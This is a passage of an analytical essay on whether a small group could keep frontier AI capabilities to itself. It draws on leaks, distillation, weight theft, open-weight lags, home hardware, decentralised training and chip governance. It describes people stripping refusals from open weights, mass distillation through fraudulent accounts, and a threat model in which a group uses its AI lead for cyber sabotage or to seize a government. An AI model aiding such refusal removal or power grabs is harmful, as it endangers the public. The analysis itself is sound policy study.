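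It is harder to stop people from leaving. A researcher who changes jobs can't lawfully take files, but will remember which experiments failed, and that could save the new employer months of computing. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so companies rely on pay, confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. Trade-secret law mostly takes effect after secrets have been taken. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology, years after he had copied them.

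A rumour passes on much less information than an employee does. In November 2026 Anthropic was withholding a result produced by unreleased Claude models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws* describes it as a new method for solving some of the mathematical problems behind two encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, and according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), other researchers heard of the finding after a workshop at MIT in the middle of the month. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of growing rumours, including false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA, a much more widely used method.

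Anthropic published the papers on 30 November. The attack had nothing to do with RSA, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist, told NPR that it would matter only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth or more". Outsiders had learned within two weeks that a result existed, but many were badly wrong about what it was. None of this gave a rival the model that had found it. A company that showed its drafts to nobody would presumably have kept the result's existence secret for longer.

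### Training a copy on a model's answers

Distillation passes on more of the capability itself. The copier sends a hosted model large numbers of prompts and trains another model on the answers. This takes accounts on the hosted model, a fairly strong model to train, and compute, but not the original weights.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is within what a busy programmer could produce, so a single account would not necessarily look suspicious. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The same month OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to a House committee,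 and Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models. Outsiders cannot properly check these claims, and Anthropic used its own to argue for export controls on chips, which it already favoured.

If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens each, 16 million of them would contain 32 billion tokens. The training run in the earlier example used 10 trillion, about 300 times as many. Distillation on this scale can't replace the main part of training. It is more useful afterwards, for training a model to reason, write code or use tools as a better one does, so it mostly helps developers who are already fairly close to the frontier.

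A company can make distillation harder by hiding its model's reasoning, checking customers' identities and closing accounts that send suspicious patterns of requests. Safeguards against misuse might also help, because a copier can't train on an answer about exploiting software if a classifier blocks it. The Decoder reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin on cyber exploits and raised distillation as a possible reason. The gap would be consistent with classifiers blocking those answers, although Moonshot may have put less work into cybersecurity.

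### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole capability at once, including whatever the developer's external filters would have blocked. The thief still needs data-centre hardware to run a large model. The stolen copy also falls behind as the developer trains better models.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, and Level 2 a professional with a few weeks and up to $10,000. Level 3 should withstand criminal gangs and insiders, such as a team of ten with $1 million. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states' cyber units, and Level 5 their top-priority operations, which might involve a thousand people and $1 billion. The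 researchers recommended keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. They thought protection against the strongest attackers would require much more investment over the coming years.

The size of the weights file gives the defender one advantage. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware) puts Kimi K3's weights at about 1.56 terabytes. A thief could copy that much in three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the data centre limited outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the copy would take 18 days, and someone might notice. That limit would still allow about 250,000 tokens of text per second, so customers could still get their answers. It wouldn't stop an insider from carrying the weights out on a disk.

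Anyone else who lawfully holds a model's weights can leak them too. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone posted them online.

A spy agency that steals a model has little reason to publish it. After such a theft, the developer would no longer be the only one with the model, but the public would not get it and might not even learn of the theft.

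### When a competitor gives a model away

Open-weight release is the only one of these channels that reliably reaches people outside large organisations. It depends on a competitor that has a strong model and would rather gain customers, influence or reputation than keep the model to itself.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the effect of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot released K3 as a hosted model and promised the weights for 27 July. It beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, while American officials and executives were taking comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. This was a narrow victory in one kind of task, and K3 did much worse on cyber exploits.

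*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer comparison. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that a hosted model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, open-weight models' lag would almost double, at least until someone else released comparable models. Either government bans or a change in business strategy at two or three companies could cause this.

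An open release also gives people abilities that hosted models withhold. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, CAISI, reports that the model never refused in ten tasks that required it to develop software exploits. It also notes that people who run the weights on their own hardware can remove any refusals a model has.

### Why measurements of the lag differ

Researchers usually measure an open-weight model's lag by finding the earliest hosted model that was as good and counting the time between the two releases. Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly report longer lags.

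Developers know the public benchmarks and can train their models to do well on them. On DeepSeek's own selection of tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind, using tests chosen in advance, some of which were not public. V4 came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in mathematics, scoring 97% on one competition to GPT-5.5's 100%. But on CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

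CAISI combines such results using a statistical model from school testing. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then rescales ability so that an extra 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 has 1,260 points and V4 has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times higher. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a big difference on hard tasks, even though the two models perform almost equally well on easy ones.

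Another reason is Epoch's rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch resamples the benchmark results many times and counts an open-weight model as level with an older hosted model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This rule favors open models. If Epoch required a higher central score, the estimated lag would be six months rather than four.

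The lag also depends on whether it is measured only on the day of an open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but its lag grew by a day every day after that. Epoch averages the lag over all days, including those between releases, while Raschka also reports the lag on release day, which will tend to be shorter.

Several people measured GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, so it shows how much these choices matter. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity and uses a set of 70 separate tasks and a group of simulated networks. One of these networks has about 20 machines, and attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert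 roughly 20 hours. The last row of the table applies the stricter rule to Epoch's published scores.

| Measure of GLM-5.2 | Comparable hosted model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | about 6 months |
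| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch index, higher central score | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | about 7 months |

Some of this spread is noise. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 150.2 to 154.0 points. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the width of that interval equals more than three months of progress.

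People also disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate has fallen from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's finding of a widening gap between American and Chinese models with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap looks steady. In September, Mozilla, which advocates open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a human. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla also calculated that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but two fitted curves are a weak basis for that prediction. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer cyber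 lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that AISI tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

Nearly all recent estimates of the lag fall between three and eight months, and the longer ones generally come from private or specialised tests. Those longer estimates are probably more relevant to a dangerous cyber capability, because a model with a high average score can still fail at a particular task. All the estimates describe past lags. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large jumps that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In CAISI's exploit tests, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks and Mythos Preview earned 57%.

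### Adding the time in-house

All these measurements start from the date when outsiders can first use the hosted model, but the developer has had it for longer. If the developer keeps a model in-house for h months and others need another L months after release to match it, the developer's advantage over people who depend on open weights lasts h + L months.

Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April, and an equal open-weight model appears on 1 August. The published lag, counted from release, is four months, but the company was ahead of the public for seven. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a four-month lag corresponds to 14 × 4/12 = 4.7 points, and a seven-month lag to 8.2.

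Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points between the best hosted and the best open-weight models in early 2026, even without counting unreleased models. The 4.7-point figure is lower mainly because it uses the generous rule for ties. Under the stricter rule, the six-month lag corresponds to 7 points, close to the measured gap.

Outsiders can't distil a model that the company never releases, because distillation requires the model's answers. They also can't test it or see which abilities are worth imitating. The published lags are for models that rivals could use from the day of release, so they may understate how long a secret model would stay ahead. Epoch and Raschka both note that companies may have had better models in private.

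This extra time is hard to estimate. A secret model's capabilities can still spread through rediscovery, departing staff and theft, and an equally advanced rival may have a similar model without either company knowing about the other's. A company might also train its public model on the secret model's answers, which could let outsiders distil some of the secret model's abilities from the public one. Secrecy probably delays the two or three strongest competitors only a little, and delays everyone who learns by copying them for longer. The company also gives up whatever customers would have paid to use the model.

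### Can a lead of months become permanent?

Forethought's argument that it can depends on AI doing AI research, with the leader's models improving their successors while rivals work with weaker ones. The Decoder reported in its article on DeepSeek V4 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said their models already speed up their research.

The difference in ability between leader and follower can grow even if the time between them stays the same. Suppose the follower is four months behind and both progress at the same speed. On 1 January the leader builds a model that doubles the speed of its research, and on 1 May the follower builds an equal model. In those four months the leader makes eight months' worth of ordinary progress, and from May both work at double speed. The follower is still four months behind, but four months of progress is now worth 9.3 points on Epoch's index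 instead of 4.7.

A larger speed-up wouldn't lengthen the lag either, as long as it comes only from the model and the follower gets an equal model four months later. The difference in ability could still become enormous. The lag grows only if the leader has an advantage that the follower doesn't gain by catching up, such as many more chips on which to run its AI researchers, or if it slows the follower down. If the follower had been relying on distillation, the leader could slow it down by ending public access.

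So far there is little sign of such a runaway. Anthropic's system card of September 2026, a document on a model's abilities and risks, reported no sustained doubling of the company's research speed. The frontier on Epoch's index has risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, whereas a strong acceleration would have bent it upwards. The lags have remained a matter of months throughout. This is decent evidence about the recent past, but it can't rule out an acceleration inside a company that released nothing. AI that can do most of a researcher's work might also have quite different effects from AI that helps with some of it.

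A leading company may also have to slow down. The Straits Times reported that Amodei said in early December that Anthropic had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Six weeks is almost half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed at the time. A company would lose little by waiting if its rivals also waited, but it can't make them do so.

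To stay ahead permanently, a small group would therefore have to use its lead of a few months to gain an advantage that lasts after others have equally good models. More computing power would be such an advantage, but a large data centre usually takes more than a year to build. In those few months the group could sign contracts for future chips and rent existing capacity, and with enough money this would leave less for its competitors. It could also lobby for restrictions on competitors, though a new law would probably take longer than a few months to pass.

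Cyberattacks are faster. With a model that finds software flaws better than anyone else's, the group could break into competitors' networks, steal their research or secretly sabotage their training runs. Much of this advantage disappears once defenders have an equal model, because they can find and repair the same flaws, including any the group has saved for later. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best hosted models to repair systems before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But if the company keeps its model to itself, defenders can't use it to prepare, and only the attacker benefits from the lag. An attacker who has already installed a hidden way into a network can also keep access after the original flaw is repaired.

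Political power would last longest. A group that used its few months to take control of a government would no longer have to out-research its rivals, because it could order them to stop.

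## What consumer hardware can and cannot do

The claim that no elite could keep AI to itself relies heavily on gaming computers, because a group that takes over a government can order a few rival companies to stop but can't easily give orders to everyone who owns such a computer. A good graphics card can already run a fairly capable model. But training a frontier model would take about a million such cards, and it would be hard to make them work together over home internet connections. Even someone whose home model is as good as a company's can't run nearly as many copies of it.

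### Running a model on one card

In August 2025 Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming card lagged behind frontier models. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500 and has 32 GB of memory. Epoch assumed it could hold models with up to 40 billion weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. According to the copy of this analysis on Longterm Wiki, the lag was six months on the Artificial Analysis index and seven months on both GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects. It was twelve months on LMArena, where people ask two anonymous models their own questions and vote for the better answer.

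Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LMArena result fits that warning, since it is harder to tune a model for questions that strangers make up on the spot. The measurements don't quite support the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that any frontier capability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. The four benchmarks mostly consist of short-answer questions, and a small model that does well on them may still fail at a task that takes hours, such as breaking into a network.

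Claims from 2026 are bolder but have weaker evidence. The investor Tunguz wrote that Gemma 4 E4B, a free Google model that runs on a phone, matched GPT-4o 23 months after GPT-4o's release. His evidence is a score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises that has been public since 2021. He calculated that the number of weights needed for that score had fallen 450-fold, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size. He also wrote that people can run a model similar to the frontier on a laptop within three or four months. The best open-weight models trail the frontier by about that long, but they are far too big for a laptop.

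### How much memory a large model needs

A computer has to keep a model's weights in memory to run the model at a useful speed. A trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 GB, which would nearly fill sixteen 32 GB graphics cards. The cards would cost about $40,000 and draw about 9 kilowatts at full load, as much as five ordinary American household circuits can supply. Developers usually train with at least 16 bits for most calculations, and people round the weights to 4 bits afterwards to save memory, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. Kimi K3's weights, at 1.56 TB, would need 49 of these cards.

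A cheaper way is to keep most of the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and accept that the model will be slow. The computer has to read every weight it uses each time it writes a token. Many large models use only a small part of their weights for any one token, so suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 32 billion at a time, or 16 GB. A top gaming card can read about 1.8 TB a second from its own memory, enough for about 110 tokens a second. Ordinary desktop memory can be read at perhaps 90 GB a second, enough for five or six tokens. That is tolerable for a conversation, but a long programming job might require a million tokens, which would take about two days. Most home computers also can't hold the 500 GB of memory this model would need.

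A household can therefore run a decent model, while a small firm or a club with $40,000 to spend can run a much better one. People can also rent data-centre chips by the hour, which is cheaper for occasional use, but a government can order cloud companies to refuse them.

### The arithmetic of training on gaming cards

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A top gaming card can do about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. In practice a training program might get 30% of that, or 6 × 10¹³, because the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so one card does about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP a year. The Grok 4 run would take it roughly 260,000 years.

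With about 960,000 cards, the run would take 100 days. Gamers very probably own that many cards of about this speed, and 100 days of electricity would cost each of them about $200 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Howard's idea of pooling gaming machines is therefore not absurd in terms of raw computing power. An H100 does only about five times as much arithmetic per second as the gaming card in this calculation. But it has more memory (80 GB instead of 32 GB), and in a data centre it can exchange data with neighbouring chips tens of thousands of times faster than a home connection allows.

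Memory is a bigger obstacle to training a model than to running one. For each weight, a training program also stores the latest correction and running averages of earlier ones. Common methods need about 16 bytes per weight, so a 32 GB card can train a model of only about 2 billion weights. Researchers are finding ways around this limit. Gwern's *‘AI hardware’ directory* lists a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues on training models of more than 100 billion weights on a single graphics processor. But the processor is still no faster, so one gaming card would need about 3,200 years to train the 100-billion-weight model from the earlier example, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

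Changing a finished model is much easier. Training a 32-billion-weight model further on 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or four days on one card, and some methods save memory by leaving nearly all the weights unchanged. Once someone else has made an open-weight model, the owner of a gaming card can therefore adapt it to a special subject or train it to stop refusing requests.

### Training over home internet connections

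The simplest way to train a model on many machines is to give each machine a complete copy of the model and its own share of the text. Each machine calculates how the weights should change to predict its text better and sends these changes to the others. All the machines then apply the average change, which keeps their copies identical, and begin the next step.

One set of changes to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, is 2 TB, or 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. A connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours to send it, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives a similar calculation for a real model, DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion weights and needed about 235,000 updates. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, with 32 bits for each change, every update would take about eight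 days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

The main remedy is to communicate less often. In 2023 Douillard and colleagues published a method called DiLoCo, in which each machine trains on its own for many steps, then sends the others only the total change in its weights over those steps. They found that machines could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which reduces the traffic 500-fold.

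The loss in quality grows with the number of machines, because their copies of the model diverge between exchanges. According to Epoch AI, going from one machine to eight lowers quality as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 machines would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to train an equally good model. This is only a rough indication, because it extrapolates far beyond eight machines.

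The machines can also send less data each time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes a successor to DiLoCo that divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each block. It uses 2 bits for the size of a change and 12 bits for its position in the block, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending all 4,096 changes at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. The machine keeps a slowly fading record of the changes it leaves out and adds this record to the next round, so a small change that keeps pointing the same way eventually gets sent. This scheme shrinks the 2 TB update to about 27 GB, which takes 36 minutes to send instead of 44 hours. The machines in the Covenant run exchanged updates only once every 30 steps.

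A gaming card still can't take part in this way, because each participant needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model and the data structures used to train it. For a model with 72 billion weights, that is over a terabyte. Instead, each card could hold a few layers of the model and pass its intermediate results to the next card. The 72-billion-weight model would need at least 36 gaming cards, and each card would have to send about 16 KB forward and 16 KB back for every token. A connection of 100 megabits per second could handle about 380 tokens a second, while the card itself could process about 5,000. Pluralis Research, which works on this approach, has reported compressing the intermediate results by up to 100 times, which would make the connection fast enough. The company has used a network of volunteers to train a model with 7.5 billion weights, so the approach has worked for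 a model about a tenth the size of Covenant-72B.

### The largest decentralised runs

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) proposes separate meanings for two terms that people often use interchangeably. Training would be called "distributed" when a single developer runs it across several of its own sites, as with GPT-4.5, and "decentralised" when many independent parties contribute computers. Only decentralised training would help people whom a developer or a government had shut out.

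Covenant-72B's developers announced it in March 2026. It is the largest decentralised training run anyone has completed, according to Lidin and colleagues. The table compares it with two earlier runs. The computation figures use the rule of six FLOP per weight per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Computation | Share of Grok 4's run | MMLU score |
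|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 1/8,300 | 32.7% |
| Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/1,700 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/1,050 | 67.1% |

Covenant-72B scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B, which got 65.6% in the same tests after training on nearly twice as many tokens. So the method seems to sacrifice little quality at this size. But Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Clark (2026) wrote in his AI research newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024.

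Anyone could join the Covenant run without permission, so strangers could send useless work or copy each other's. A checking program tested some contributions by measuring whether they improved the model on a small sample of text. It also checked whether a contribution helped more with the text the participant was supposed to have used than with other text, and penalised it if not. Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. This system is a decent solution to the problem of trust, and it means that a government couldn't stop such a run just by pressuring one company.

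However, the participants used data-centre chips, not home computers. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, which together do as much arithmetic as about ninety gaming cards, and around twenty participants were active at a time. INTELLECT-1 also ran on data-centre chips, using up to 112 H100s. These runs show that people can train a model together without owning a data centre, but both runs used the kind of chip that governments would find easiest to control.

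Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that decentralised training would change the politics of AI, because much policy assumes that only a few organisations can gather enough computers. He predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion weights by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was in training by then. Progress since its completion has been less clear. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a crypto company's blog post, reported plans for a much larger model on the same part of the network. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a model produced there in August, which has only 10 billion weights. Victor's *Bittensor This Week*, a report on a site that promotes the network, describes a demonstration of training with 176 billion weights across four sites, which is far short of a completed run.

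Epoch AI expects decentralised training to keep growing without reaching the frontier this decade. The largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier models in recent years. If both trends held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but too few people may contribute. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP a second. Training at that speed for 100 days would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4 but a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total. Bitcoin's network, with about $30 billion in equipment, shows that people will contribute far more when they expect to get paid. The same money could build a data centre capable of a 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP run. But people seeking a profit would presumably buy the most efficient chips, as the Covenant participants did, rather than use gaming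 cards.

Reasoning models offer volunteers a more promising role. Much of their training consists of having the model attempt many problems and reinforcing the successful attempts. Separate machines can make the attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only text, which is tiny compared with a set of weight changes. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, trained INTELLECT-2 this way with more than 800 contributing machines, starting from Alibaba's open-weight model QwQ-32B. If the large developers stopped publishing weights, volunteers could keep improving the last good model they had, but they would fall further behind with each new generation they couldn't download.

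The large companies can use all these methods too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one company could train a single model across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, using 10 gigawatts in total. The methods reduce the volunteers' disadvantage in bandwidth but not in the number of chips.

### Could someone conscript the world's phones?

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, recommends that the United States and China jointly control AI chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Such a deal would fail if either country could secretly train a dangerous model on hardware outside it. Astral Codex Ten, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, reports the group's estimate that one frontier training run would take about 5–10%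 of all the phones and computers in the world. A government might conceivably enlist that many, but it couldn't do so secretly.

The estimate looks reasonable on a rough check. If about seven billion phones and computers are in use, 5–10% of them is 350 to 700 million. To do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, each would have to contribute between 80 and 165 billion FLOP a second, day and night. The graphics processor in a recent phone can do roughly a trillion, so the estimate leaves room for phones to run at about a tenth of their speed, or for a larger run than Grok 4's. If phones took part only while charging at night, the run would need about three times as many.

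The 5–10% figure makes consumer hardware seem safer than it is, because it is an average over mostly weak devices. Someone who used only the best gaming machines would need about a million, or less than 0.02% of the total. A government could also buy a million gaming cards for about $2.5 billion and connect them with fast cables in warehouses, avoiding the problems with home internet connections. This would also be hard to keep secret, because the government would need a very large share of the supply of top cards and over 500 megawatts of electricity. But it seems much more feasible than commandeering half a billion phones.

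Consumer computing power is growing slowly compared with that of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten predicts that the world's consumer computing power will only double by the mid-2030s, unless AI causes an economic boom. Under Plan A, governments might have to limit or redesign consumer chips once it has doubled. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. After three years at that rate, it would be about 16 times as high. Howard said in 2023 that gamers had more computing power than AI companies. Whether or not that was true then, the balance has since shifted toward AI companies.

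### One copy at home and thirty thousand in a data centre

Anthropic has reported running roughly 30,000 agents at once. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a multi-step task by itself, such as writing, testing and correcting a program. A gaming card can handle several conversations with a small model at once, but someone running a large agent at home will often have just one.

The small firm in the earlier example needed only a few copies to check its eighty programs, and someone who wants legal advice or a tutor needs only one. Some dangerous uses also require few copies. A person who wants to know how to make a poison needs only one correct answer, so an elite that kept all the data centres could not prevent this by running more copies than everyone else.

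The number of agents matters when a job divides into many independent parts, as the search of a million programs did in the same example. Other such jobs include watching a large population, holding a personal conversation with every voter in a district, and much of the work in a research laboratory testing thousands of variations on an idea. These are also the uses that would help a small group rule many people. Extra agents help much less when each step of a job depends on the one before. A hundred consecutive one-hour steps take 100 hours no matter how many agents are available.

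Having more copies can also make up for a lack of skill. Suppose an agent finds a working attack on a certain program in 1% of its attempts, each attempt takes an hour, and a test shows at once whether the attack works. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 95% for 300 attempts. A company with 30,000 agents can make all 300 attempts in one hour, while someone with one agent at home needs twelve and a half days. Comparing the two models on a single attempt would not reveal this difference. The advantage is smaller for questions of judgement, such as which political strategy to follow, because there is no quick way to tell which of 300 answers is best.

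The companies' stock of chips is hard to match. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, or up to about 20 million of the gaming cards in the training sum. This was about a quarter of the world's AI chips, and much of the rest belonged to other large companies, including Google and Meta. Software improvements have widened the advantage. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

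### When data centres outbid everyone else

Good hardware could become too expensive for private individuals even if no law restricts it. Data-centre chips and home computers need memory from many of the same manufacturers. In 2025 Micron, one of the three companies that make most of the world's memory chips, announced that it was leaving the consumer memory business. Gwern notes beside the announcement's title that this was in favour of memory for AI.

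Data centres can usually pay more for hardware than home users can, because they use it more. Someone who runs a model at home for one hour a day has to justify the whole price of a card with that hour. A company that runs the same card for 20 hours a day can spread the price over 20 times as many hours, and its customers pay for every hour. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. As long as that continues, cloud companies have good reason to buy all the hardware that factories can make, and manufacturers have good reason to serve them first.

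High prices exclude people slowly, and people keep the computers they already own. Other companies still sell memory to consumers, and manufacturers will build more factories if prices stay high. A small group also couldn't rely on high prices for exclusive access, because competitors with money, such as large companies and governments, could keep buying. But high prices do exclude households, universities and small firms, which widely owned hardware was supposed to protect. They would have nobody to sue, because no one had ordered their exclusion.

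### What today's frontier will need in a few years

The amount of hardware needed for a given level of ability is falling quickly, which helps people who run models at home. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on difficult benchmarks fell five- to tenfold a year. Astral Codex Ten gives a faster fall, about 40-fold a year, but for the price of a single token. The price of a finished task is more useful here, because newer models often write many more tokens before they answer. Even the slower fall would outweigh a fairly large rise in memory prices. If hardware prices doubled in a year while the amount needed for a task fell to a fifth, the task would cost 40% as much as before. However, part of the measured fall comes from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, so people would not get all of it if hardware became expensive.

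Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability also falls about sixfold each year. If that rate continued, a model as good as Grok 4 would take 1,200 card-years to train after three years and 34 card-years after five. After seven years, one gaming card could do the computation in less than a year. At Epoch AI's slower estimate of about threefold a year, it would still take about 120 card-years at that point. Nobody knows whether either rate will last that long. If one did, a training run the size of Covenant-72B's, which used about a thousandth of Grok 4's computation, would be enough to match Grok 4 after about four years at the faster rate or six at the slower one.

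Meanwhile, developers have been increasing the computation in their largest training runs about fivefold a year, on top of the savings from better methods. A group with the largest data centres could therefore keep having the best model, although it could not stop others from eventually matching any particular model it had built. If a capability is dangerous in itself, such as designing a new virus, keeping it exclusive only postpones the danger. But if the danger is that one group has much better AI than everybody else, matching what that group had five years ago doesn't help the others much.

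People outside the large companies will benefit from better training methods only if they learn about them. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went on experiments, which few others could afford to repeat. DeepSeek and other developers have published many of the methods that make training cheaper. If all the leading developers stopped publishing them, the amount of computation needed would fall quickly for those developers but much more slowly for everyone else, and a consumer graphics card would take much longer than seven years to catch up with Grok 4.

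## Tracking and limiting AI chips through the supply chain

As long as training a frontier model takes huge numbers of data-centre chips, a government can influence who trains one by deciding who gets the chips. It can do this with licences, inspections and sales records, without taking anyone's computer. Policy researchers call this compute governance, and most of them want it to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model in secret. But a group that wanted the best AI for itself could use the same controls.

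### From the chip designer to the data centre

Only a few companies handle an AI chip before it reaches its user. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and Huawei designs them in China. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips in factories called fabs, though Intel in the United States and SMIC in China also have fabs. The most advanced fabs depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Server makers build the chips into servers, often eight in each, which AI companies and cloud firms install in data centres.

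A government can intervene at any of these points, but some interventions work much faster than others. A ban on selling ASML's machines to a country limits the chips that country can make years later, while a cloud firm can cut off a customer within hours.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, because compute can be detected, withheld from users and measured, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. The nineteen authors, some of them at OpenAI, disagreed about which controls would be desirable.

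Large-scale AI training is detectable because it takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the largest systems have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. The survey used public data to list over 500 systems, but these made up only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing. Inspectors with access to sales records and electricity bills would presumably find much more.

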